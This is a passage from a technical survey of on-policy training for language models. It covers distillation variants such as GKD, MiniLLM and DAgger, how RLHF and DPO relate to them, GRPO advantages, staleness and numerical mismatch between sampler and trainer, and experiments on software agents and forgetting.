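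ImitKD differs from DAgger in two ways, both of which save computation. It takes one gradient step on each batch and then discards the batch, instead of refitting the student to all the data so far. It also mixes whole answers rather than single steps, so the teacher only has to score text during training, not generate it.

Agarwal and colleagues generalized the idea in a method called GKD, for generalized knowledge distillation. Its loss is

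(1 − μ) · E_recorded[D] + μ · E_student[D],

where D is the average difference between the teacher's and the student's next-token distributions along an answer, and μ is the share of answers that come from the student. With μ = 0 this is ordinary distillation on fixed text, and with μ = 1 all the answers are the student's. Agarwal and colleagues classify ImitKD as the case with μ = 0.5 and forward KL. D can also be reverse KL or a measure in between, and they found that the best choice depended on the task. With forward KL and μ = 1, GKD is essentially DAgger without the growing dataset, since the teacher's own distribution is the target on every history.

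In the same year, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, went further towards reinforcement learning. They minimized the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole answers, which corresponds to γ = 1. This was hard to do directly. Their students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and the sum over future tokens favoured short or even empty answers. Gu and colleagues made three changes:

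- They computed the immediate part of the gradient exactly, by summing over the vocabulary, and used sampling only for the effect on later tokens.
- They divided the sum over later tokens by their number, to remove the advantage of short answers.
- They sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, then reweighted the result to approximate sampling from the student alone.

The last change resembles the way DAgger mixes the expert's actions into its rollouts, although the teacher's share stays at 20% throughout.

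Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 recipe, which drew on a result from the Qwen3 team, is simpler. It samples only from the student, scores only the sampled tokens and ignores their later effects. Several 2026 methods reintroduce some of the teacher's actions. Song and Zheng report that AOPD, for example, gives the student the teacher's most probable tokens wherever the student's token did not have a positive advantage. TGPO, also from this group, supplies the teacher's top token at every position.

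Li and colleagues applied DAgger itself to a software agent. The agent trains on complete turns from the teacher, with a weight of 1, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose token probabilities are unavailable. The histories are less like the learner's own than in standard DAgger, because the teacher takes every turn in the first round and its share then falls by 20 percentage points per round but stops at 60%. DAgger's guarantee requires that share to shrink towards zero.

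### RLHF and the teacher nobody can query

RLHF's reward model is a function r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. Developers fit it to people's comparisons of pairs of answers, so that the preferred answer tends to get the higher value. Over the language model's own answers, training then maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − κ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is usually the model before this stage, and κ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. In one update, the model samples an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the software subtracts κ · log(π_θ/π_ref) at every token. It then compares the result with a baseline to get the advantages.

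The penalty has the same form as the signal in on-policy distillation, with the reference model in place of the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a developer with working RLHF code can therefore switch to distillation by changing the one line that names the model in the penalty. But RLHF's penalty keeps the model near its starting point while the reward moves it away, whereas distillation trains the student to match the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues combine the two methods by maximizing a reward while keeping the student close to a stronger teacher.

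RLHF's full objective can also be written as a kind of distillation. Define a new distribution over whole answers,

π†(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any one prompt, substituting this into the objective gives

κ · log Z(x) − κ · KL(π_θ ‖ π†).

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained, so maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to π†. For example, if the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and κ is 0.5, then π† gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

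π† is a teacher only on paper. To get its next-token probabilities halfway through an answer, someone would have to add up the rewarded probabilities of every possible ending. The reward model scores finished answers and doesn't supply those sums. RLHF can move the model towards π† by sampling answers and comparing scores, but it can't look up the right next token after a mistake, as DAgger does.

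### RLVR and group-relative advantages

A common algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates several rollouts for the same task and compares them with each other. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and every token in the rollout gets this same value.

Suppose an agent attempts a bug fix eight times and two attempts pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token in the successful rollouts gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in the failed ones gets about −0.58. A successful rollout may contain a pointless search and a failed one may contain a correct edit, but the test results don't show which actions were responsible. Over many rollouts, useful actions should appear more often in the successes, which is how training eventually separates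 them from the rest.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A model with a 1% chance of solving the task will fail all eight times in about 92% of groups, so most of the computation has no effect. Li and colleagues trained their GRPO baseline on a subset of 293 moderately difficult tasks, chosen so that groups would contain both successes and failures.

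### Learning without an expert

Like interactive imitation, RLHF and RLVR train the model on histories it produced itself, but they differ in the guidance it receives after each one. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (Jia, 2024) derives two upper bounds on how much reward a student can lose compared with its teacher. The first uses the teacher's histories, and training can estimate and reduce it from a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The second uses the student's histories and requires asking the teacher what it would do after each of them. Reinforcement learning uses the student's histories without a teacher to ask, so a model that misreads a file learns to recover only if at least one rollout happens to recover and scores better than the others.

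The amount of feedback differs too. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens the rollout contains. If the model passes only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits. A teacher's token-by-token signal can carry more than one bit per rollout, and it is available before the rollout ends.

On-policy distillation falls between DAgger and reinforcement learning. It can query a teacher on every history, but its sampled-token form scores only the tokens the student sampled. Early in training, a weak student's rollouts on long tasks often fail before they reach anything worth learning from, so Li and colleagues kept the teacher involved in their rollouts.

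Training without an expert also removes a limit, because a test suite can reward a solution that no available teacher would have found. Distillation would make that solution less probable if the teacher gave it a lower probability than the student did, because the loss is lowest when their probabilities match.

Song and Zheng report that students trained with γOPD sometimes exceeded this limit and scored above their teachers, but the method also used a verifiable reward, and a student smaller than its teacher still scored below its teacher. Another method they describe, G-OPD, sets a target beyond the teacher by exaggerating the difference between the teacher and a reference model. This helped on some mathematics and coding tasks, but too much exaggeration led to worse and longer answers.

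### Preference training on fixed data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples. It relies on the formula for π†, which can be rearranged to express the reward through the ratio of π† to the reference model. Z(x) cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The policy can therefore be fitted directly to pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, by minimizing −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

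m = κ · log[ π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − κ · log[ π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ].

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on both changes is κ · σ(−m), which is largest when the model ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one.

DPO thus has the same target as RLHF, but its histories and actions come from a fixed dataset, as in behaviour cloning. Unlike SFT on good answers, it can teach the model that a recorded mistake was bad. But the model gets no feedback on new mistakes it starts to make during training.

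The dataset may consist of the model's own answers from before training. Song and Zheng note that these samples were on-policy when collected but become stale as the model changes, and that rescoring them updates the feedback but not the histories. Developers can reduce the problem by generating new pairs between rounds. But new samples alone do not make a method on-policy distillation. Song and Zheng give the example of SPIN, which repeatedly contrasts the previous model's answers with fixed demonstrations. SPIN has no teacher to advise the model on how to continue its own partial answers.

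### The same model as teacher

A teacher doesn't have to be a larger model. In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays both roles, and the teacher's copy has extra information in its context. *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a paper from 2026, introduced a version for mathematics called OPSD. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) gives the student only the question, while the teacher also receives a verified solution. The student writes its own attempt, and training reduces the difference between

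π_θ( · | h)  and  π_T( · | h, z)

at every token, where z is the solution. The approach assumes that a model can often explain or continue a correct solution that it could not have found itself.

The loss can be any of the divergences above. The implementation in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses forward KL and caps the contribution of each possible next token at 0.05. Forward KL makes it closer to DAgger than the reverse-KL recipe, because the teacher's full distribution is the target even for tokens the student did not sample.

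The teacher's extra information can take several forms. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) starts from expert demonstrations, as SFT does. Its method, SDFT, puts the demonstration in the teacher's context and lets the student write its own answer, so the demonstration provides guidance on the student's own histories. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists other options, including an instruction to be concise or, when no verified solution exists, the majority answer from several attempts.

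Feedback on a failed attempt can also serve as the extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this approach SDPO. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, the student answers without feedback, and the teacher then scores the same tokens with the feedback added to its context. If a program failed because an index was out of range, RLVR would record only a zero. In SDPO, one rollout and one error message produce a signal at every token, and the message can lower the teacher's probability for the tokens that caused the failure.

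*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) constructs extra information separately for each of an agent's turns. The agent can then learn from a failed rollout even if nobody has written down the correct action for any turn.

*Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (Hao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-distillation" in another sense, for methods that fine-tune a model on its own answers, often after filtering out the wrong ones. These methods don't use a better-informed copy of the model to score the tokens. In the unified objective, the filter gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

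A self-teacher with a solution in its context has the same weakness as the expert who already knows which door is locked. It may assign a high probability to the correct next step without doing the work that a model without the solution would need to find it. The student can then learn to state such steps with confidence, but at deployment it has no solution to take them from. *VASPO* (2026) cites studies that identify problem-specific information as one cause of failure in this kind of training.

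## How far are the training samples really the deployed model's own?

The case for on-policy training assumes that the policy generating the training rollouts is the one people later use. This is never exactly true, because every update changes the policy. Developers release the model produced by the last update, which generated none of its training data. At best, "on-policy" means that each rollout came from the model as it was just before the update that used it.

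Many training systems don't meet even this standard. To save time, they train on rollouts from older weights and use different software to generate text and to compute updates. After training, people also run the model with new sampling settings, instructions and programs.

### Rollouts from older weights

*MOLT* (2026), which describes a training framework, points out that one agent rollout may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool. A trainer that waits for the slowest rollout leaves expensive hardware idle. Many developers therefore use asynchronous systems, in which some machines generate rollouts continuously while others update the weights, and the generating machines receive the new weights only from time to time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a large model trained this way on coding and search tasks.

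The resulting lag is called staleness. *KnitTrans* (2026) defines it for each token, so a token written by version 40 of the model and used for training at version 45 has a staleness of 5. Some systems load new weights in the middle of a rollout, and *AsyncWebRL* (2026), a study of web agents, notes that several versions can then contribute to one rollout. Long rollouts also become stale because they span more updates, according to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), so an agent's longest tasks tend to supply its oldest data.

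Asynchronous training can also change which rollouts the trainer receives. Short rollouts finish first, so a trainer that takes them as they arrive starts with too few long ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model could then learn a false connection between length and reward.

The faster a model is changing, the less staleness it tolerates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Training stayed stable only while the product of the two was below a roughly constant limit, so doubling the interval between transfers roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. Above the limit, reward eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate could delay the collapse without preventing it, so a long period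 of rising reward did not prove that training was stable.

### Two engines with the same weights

Even with current weights, the sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM, a program for fast text generation, and FSDP, a common training backend. For certain tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

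The disagreement starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Fast software chooses the order partly by how many requests it is processing at once. In an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A deployed model's exact policy can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

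The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models because they send each token through only some of their sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the number format. The next number after 1 that the popular BF16 format can represent is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in the older FP16 format. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

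Qi and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should reach close to 100% accuracy on such a set. With BF16, standard GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another before getting worse. With FP16 for both sampling and training, accuracy reached about 99%. They do not claim that FP16 is best for every model, since its smaller range could cause overflows in very large ones.

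Engineers can also remove the difference completely. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the sampler and trainer gave bitwise identical results. Generating 1,000 short texts then took 42 seconds instead of 26, with code not yet fully optimized. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* achieved the same agreement between vLLM and FSDP when the two split a model across different numbers of processors.

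### How a 0.1% difference adds up

Small differences matter because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens and the trainer gives each one a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did. The ratio of the two probabilities for the whole response is

1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000.

If the trainer's probabilities are all 0.1% lower, the ratio is about 1/22,000. In both cases the two policies would behave almost identically at any single token.

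The example depends on the differences all having the same sign. If each difference is randomly +0.1% or -0.1% instead, they mostly cancel, and the ratio lies between about 0.8 and 1.2 in 95% of responses.

### Importance weights, truncation and clipping

The standard repair for both staleness and numerical differences is importance weighting. If π_sample wrote the responses and training should reflect π_train, then for any quantity f(y),

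E[f(y)] under π_train = E[ (π_train(y) / π_sample(y)) · f(y) ] under π_sample.

If the sampler writes a response twice as often as the trainer's policy would, that response gets a weight of one half. These weights make the average correct but can also make it extremely noisy. If one response in a batch of 512 has a weight of 22,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, that response accounts for about 98% of the total weight.

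Developers reduce the noise in several ways:

- Token-level weights use the ratio for each token separately. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this corrects the choice of token after a given history but not how often that history occurs. The histories remain those of the sampler.
- Truncation caps the weight, for example by counting every ratio above 2 as 2. This biases the update. Yu and colleagues found that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about.
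- Masking discards tokens or responses whose ratio is too far from 1, along with whatever they could have taught.
- Clipping, which GRPO takes from an earlier algorithm called PPO, stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. It limits the size of the change but doesn't restore the right average.

Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra pass that computes the ratios adds about 25% to training compute. They also argue that weighting leaves a "deployment gap", because it optimizes the trainer's version of the policy while users get the sampler's. In their BF16 experiments, masking whole responses was the only correction that kept GRPO stable. GRPO with this masking reached 34% on a mathematics competition, compared with 39% for FP16. Noise from the correction may explain part of that difference.

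In the training-inference mismatch study mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues tested the repairs on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model learning to solve number puzzles. One sampler used FP8, an 8-bit number format, and another kept the initial weights for all 40 training steps. The untrained model solved 8.2% of test problems, and on-policy training raised this to 46.5%.

| Correction | Accuracy with FP8 sampler | Accuracy with stale sampler |
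|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated token weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

If every possible next token has the same advantage, the update should be zero, because the probabilities can't all rise at once. When the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's, the tokens' effects no longer cancel, and the model drifts towards or away from the sampler, so score centering subtracts this drift from the update.

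It was enough for the FP8 sampler, because the numerical error stayed about the same size throughout training. On long responses, the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 7,000, yet the error left in the centered updates was no larger than their ordinary noise. A huge ratio for the whole response therefore does not by itself spoil training. Staleness did more damage because an error in one update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next error larger.

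Weighting can't correct for this process indefinitely. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, training with truncated weights stopped tracking on-policy training at step 11, when a few large weights had reduced the effective number of samples to less than half the batch. Li and colleagues suggest updating the sampler's model parameters at that point. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports a similar failure for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, where training on rollouts 10 steps old collapsed even with the most durable truncation method tested.

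The evidence from agent tasks is more limited. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent spent ten days reproducing a published result on asynchronous training for such tasks. At two model sizes, the uncorrected policy collapsed when the data was too stale, while a version with importance weights remained stable. Other training algorithms may not need this correction. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. When half the policies were current and the others were up to 128 updates old, the final score was 66.4%, compared with 72.7% for synchronous training. In a harsher test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, almost all the data was stale and the score was 3.9 percentage points lower than with synchronous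 training.

Even GRPO may not strictly need on-policy data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the basic form of GRPO's update without assuming any particular source of rollouts. This helps justify learning from old rollouts, but a model that learns from them still hasn't trained on the histories its current policy produces.

### Text that the model did not write

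Developers sometimes deliberately include text from another source, for example by taking a recorded conversation and having the model write only the last reply. That reply is sampled on-policy, but the assistant's earlier turns come from another model or a person, whereas at deployment the model would have written them itself. The user's turns are also fixed, so if the model would have asked earlier which file to delete, the recorded user can't answer, because they were replying to something else.

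Text from another model can also be useful. In *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model checked rollouts as the student generated them and replaced faulty passages with short corrections. On mathematics problems, the student generated up to 512 tokens between checks, and the stronger model made at most four corrections of up to 64 tokens each. Even this small share of outside text can make importance ratios unstable over a whole response, so they used a training objective that does not need them. The students scored up to 9.44 percentage points higher than the best competing method on mathematics and coding tests. Moderate amounts of correction worked best, and the stronger model stopped intervening after the first phase of training.

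### Settings chosen at deployment

Developers can remove staleness and numerical differences if they accept slower training or generation. The remaining gaps depend on how people run the finished model, starting with how software picks each token.

Reinforcement learning often samples at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Qi and colleagues cite recommended settings of temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for the model in their main experiments. A temperature of 0.6 raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-p 0.95 then keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach 95%.

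Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The deployment temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p then removes the second token completely, so a choice the model made one time in ten during training never occurs in use. This change is far larger than a 0.1% numerical difference, but it may do less harm because stricter settings mostly remove unlikely tokens, which may include many mistakes, and the histories that remain were also possible in training. A temperature above the training value makes rare histories more common. The experiments by Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without top-p, so they do not measure this effect.

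The training samples also depend on the program around the model. In Tunix, Google's library for post-training, developers specify the system prompt, the tools, the code that reads tool calls and the agent program as part of the training setup. If someone later replaces any of these, the same weights receive histories constructed differently from those in training.

Some changes are easy to miss, such as those that may occur when a program saves the model's output as text and converts it back into tokens for the next turn. The same word can then be split differently, so the model receives a token sequence it did not generate. GLM-5's developers prevented this in training by passing the original tokens along, but an agent program that stores only text can bring the problem back.

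Summarising can change the history much more. An agent that never filled its context in training may, on a longer task, have to continue from a summary instead of the full record. If the training program makes the model summarise, the model can practise working from its own summaries. But if a different program decides when to summarise or what to keep in deployment, the model may again face histories unlike those in training, even if its weights, tools and sampling settings are the same.

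## Does training on own samples help because it removes mismatch?

Models trained on their own samples often do better than models trained on recorded text, as we would expect if mismatch were harmful. But the two kinds of training usually differ in other ways too. An on-policy method may use a different teacher, give more feedback, minimize a different loss, discard different rollouts or change the model less. Any of these differences could improve performance even if mismatch did no harm.

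This question came up earlier in preference training, which can use either the model's current answers or a fixed dataset. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* cites Tajwar and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's own answers can help even when they are not very good. It also cites Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that such answers are not always the best data and that their value depends on the stage of training. Distillation has since allowed a cleaner test, because a teacher can give its token probabilities after any history, whoever wrote it.

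### Dense and sparse feedback

The best-known result in favour of on-policy distillation comes from the Qwen3 team, whose figures Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. A student trained by off-policy distillation scored 55.0% on AIME'24, a competition mathematics benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same kind of starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the scores were 55.6% for off-policy distillation, 61.3% for reinforcement learning and 63.3% for on-policy distillation.

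Both of the later methods trained on the student's own samples, so mismatch can't explain the difference between them. The most obvious candidate is dense feedback, since distillation scores every token while RL scores only the finished answer. Another is that the teacher could solve problems the student couldn't yet solve. The table includes no student that continued with off-policy distillation, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from using the student's own histories.

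Thinking Machines Lab's replication includes such a comparison, but only as an estimate. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 60% on AIME'24 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from the SFT trend, the lab estimated that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. That would take 9 times as much computation as the distillation stage, or 30 times if generating the teacher's solutions is included. However, along with the histories, the teacher changed from QwQ-32B to Qwen3-8B, and the loss changed from forward to reverse KL.

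Thinking Machines Lab tested dense feedback more directly. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. In both runs, the model trained on its own samples. RL needed 70 gradient steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached it in fewer than 10. With shorter rollouts and smaller batches as well, distillation used 50 to 100 times less computation. Part of this reduction arose because the teacher had already found a good strategy. The lab describes RL as spending most of its computation on search.

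In a further run, the student trained on a single calculus problem about a limit for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and roughly matched the teacher's AIME'24 score. Its attempts at that problem can't have covered the histories that arise in a competition on many other topics, so a student can learn something useful from distillation without training on those histories.

### Software agents

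Mismatch should matter more for agents, whose histories are longer and include the consequences of their actions. In their DAgger study, Li and colleagues compared several training methods using Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter teacher. They tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with human-checked descriptions and tests, and could run 466 of its 500 tasks.

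| Method | Who produced the histories | Training data | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | Student | 293 tasks | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | Teacher | 684 successful rollouts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | Student | Up to 2,560 rollouts | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student first, then teacher | Up to 2,560 rollouts | 24.5% | 27.3% |
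| DAgger-style | Student and teacher in alternation | Up to 2,560 rollouts | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO trained only on the student's own rollouts and gained half a point or less, while SFT at least doubled both scores despite its mismatch. This is weak evidence against on-policy data in general, because GRPO used fewer tasks and a lower learning rate, and its only feedback was the test result. It did generate about 7,000 rollouts, so the student had plenty of exposure to its own histories, but it had no teacher to show it what to do after them.

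The comparison between SFT and OPD is closer, because the same teacher supervised both. OPD's advantage is 0.5 points at 4B, or about two tasks, and 2.8 points at 8B, or about 13 tasks. But SFT trained only on rollouts that passed the tests, whereas OPD also trained on failed attempts that ended with a valid submission. They also used different losses and learning rates, so even the 8B gain could have several causes.

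DAgger-style training beat OPD by 3.9 points at 4B and 3.6 at 8B, although the teacher still took at least 60% of the turns. Its histories therefore resembled the deployed student's less than OPD's did. If similarity to deployment mattered most, OPD should have scored higher. The DAgger-style student had other advantages, including complete teacher actions as labels and rollouts that were more likely to make useful progress.

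A larger dataset doesn't fully explain DAgger's lead over SFT. Li and colleagues compared 4B students at matched numbers of effective training samples, on a fixed subset of 100 SWE-bench tasks. SFT peaked at 20% of tasks solved, while DAgger-style training reached 26%. With about 3,000 samples, OPD reached only 13%, compared with 20% for DAgger-style training. This fits the explanation that a student's own rollouts are poor training data early on.

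### Experts who take over partway

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of the histories. The student starts a software task, and after a random number of turns between 0 and 30, an expert model takes over and finishes it. They keep only rollouts that pass the tests and use only the expert's turns as training targets. In one example, the student searched 29 turns for a bug without finding it, and the expert then found and fixed it. An ordinary expert demonstration would probably never contain such a history.

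Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied both the full demonstrations and the corrections for a 32-billion-parameter student. The student initially scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and 36.0% after SFT on 3,000 full demonstrations. Training instead on 2,000 full demonstrations and 961 corrections, almost the same number of rollouts, brought it to 40.0%. In a smaller comparison, 961 full demonstrations and 961 corrections beat 2,000 full demonstrations by 4.6 points. The expert, the form of training and the success filter were the same, so this is good evidence that an expert's actions help the student more when they follow histories that the student began.

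This result doesn't establish that the histories had to come from this student. The student had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's demonstrations, so it may have gained from seeing more varied situations. Rollouts started by another weak model might have worked too. Lauffer and colleagues also varied the point at which the expert took over. With training sets of equal size, switching during turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. Longer student histories may help a little, but the highest and lowest scores differ by about eight tasks.

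Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether filtering by success explains the benefit of on-policy training. If it did, a student should improve by imitating its own successful rollouts. The 7-billion-parameter student improved little or not at all, and the 32-billion-parameter student got much worse. Even in the mixed rollouts, adding the student's turns as targets lowered the larger model's score from 40.0% to 31.8%, close to its score before training.

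Some of the successful rollouts contained bad habits, such as reading files over and over. Removing the repetitive ones, fewer than 4% of the total, raised the larger student's score by 3.6 points. These rollouts had passed the tests because some tasks were easy enough to solve despite the wasted steps. SFT on successes differs from RL, which also makes unsuccessful actions less probable and collects new samples as the model changes. Still, the result shows that a rollout can be on-policy and successful without being good training data.

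### Measuring the mismatch

A better score is indirect evidence of reduced mismatch, so some researchers measure how the student's behaviour or histories differ from the teacher's. Lauffer and colleagues embedded histories with a text-embedding model and compared their distributions turn by turn, using ten tasks and 50 rollouts from each model. The distance between student and expert rose sharply from about turn 10 to turn 30 and then more slowly, even though the students had trained on the expert's demonstrations. Two samples of the expert's own rollouts stayed close.

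This confirms that the histories drift apart, but it doesn't show how much the drift hurts, because a student can depart from the expert without making a mistake. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* notes that merely taking a different approach to a problem can produce a very different rollout.

Li and colleagues instead measured how much the student's next-token probabilities differed from the teacher's after histories the student had produced. They generated one rollout on each of 100 tasks and averaged the reverse KL over its tokens. The SFT student's reverse KL fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training but later rose to 0.126. Under DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. After about 3,000 samples, the DAgger-style student was already close to 0.10, while the OPD student was still near 0.126.

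The rise under SFT is what the mismatch argument predicts if the student imitates the teacher's histories ever more closely and neglects its own. Overfitting to 684 rollouts, which the student saw three times each, could produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, one could calculate

E[D(h)] over student histories − E[D(h)] over teacher histories,

where D(h) is the disagreement between the two models after history h. Exposure bias should increase this difference, whereas a student that had become worse everywhere would also disagree more with the teacher on the teacher's histories. Li and colleagues reported only the first term. The rise in disagreement also had little visible effect on performance, since the SFT student's score on the 100-task subset fell by only one task from its peak.

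Some earlier results also suggest that exposure bias can be small. In the 2020 translation study, reducing it did not necessarily improve results on familiar text, and Sinha and colleagues' thinking models did well even when the preceding record was full of wrong answers. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth in error as the classical bound for behaviour cloning, but this is also a worst case, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary model.

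Training on the student's own samples may not be the only way to reduce the bias. *DistillLens* (2026) reports that a method using only fixed outputs reduced the bias substantially compared with standard distillation. The method was competitive with on-policy methods and trained much faster.

*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) applied on-policy distillation to one part of each rollout at a time, and feedback on the early tokens helped more than feedback on later ones. After 30 steps, feedback on the first 1,024 tokens gave 34.8% on AIME'24, compared with 40.0% for the whole rollout and between 15.8% and 23.8% for later windows of about the same length. If errors accumulate along an answer, one might have expected feedback on the later tokens to matter most.

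This doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because a better beginning also changes every history that follows. In *O²PD* (2026), training on only the first 20% of each rollout also made the student agree more with its teacher on the remaining 80%. The student also solved more problems when it continued from a longer piece of the teacher's solution. That result is harder to interpret, because a longer piece leaves the student with less work to do as well as fewer of its own mistakes to deal with.

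### Less forgetting

On-policy training may also help by doing less damage to the model's existing skills. Fine-tuning on a new task can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse at skills the new data doesn't exercise. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) describes two papers that found less forgetting under on-policy RL than under SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) attributes this to RL's tendency to find solutions close to the initial policy in KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) emphasizes on-policy data and reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few of the target's main options.

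Several policies may solve a new task equally well. RL reinforces answers that the model already produces sometimes, so it may settle on a policy near the starting point. SFT pulls the model towards the policy that produced the data, which can be much further away. The RL-trained model could then do better on other tasks even if neither model had trouble continuing after its own mistakes.

Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to restore a skill that a model had lost in training. Qwen3-8B initially scored 85% on a test of following instructions. Training it on a mixture of company documents and general chat data improved its knowledge of the documents but lowered this score to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and knowledge of the documents rose further, from 36% to 41%. The teacher still had the behaviour the student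 had lost, so the recovery depended on the choice of teacher as well as on the student's samples.

Thinking Machines Lab also ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using the model's own answers. At first there was no mismatch, because the answers came from the policy being trained. Yet the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab attributes this to finite batches, which never match the model's probabilities exactly, so each update moves the model slightly and the fixed answers gradually become off-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this because it generates new answers and pulls the model back toward a fixed teacher.

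Di and colleagues offer an explanation based on the loss instead of the histories. They consider a student learning from several teachers, one of which can be the student's initial policy. Minimizing forward KL makes the student's probabilities an ordinary weighted average of the teachers', while minimizing reverse KL makes them a geometric average, which multiplies the teachers' probabilities, takes a root and rescales the result.

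Suppose a student learns from two equally weighted teachers on a question with two possible answers. If an expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and an uninformative teacher gives it 0.5, the student gives it about 0.75 under forward KL, which averages the teachers' probabilities, and 0.91 under reverse KL, which takes their normalized geometric average. Reverse KL preserves more of the expert's confidence here. But if the second teacher is misleading and gives the right answer only 0.0001, the student's probability is about 0.50 under forward KL and 0.09 under reverse KL. Di and colleagues suggest that this could help explain both the benefits of on-policy distillation and its fragility. But their theory pairs on-policy training with reverse KL, so an experiment is needed to separate the two effects.

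### Changing only the histories

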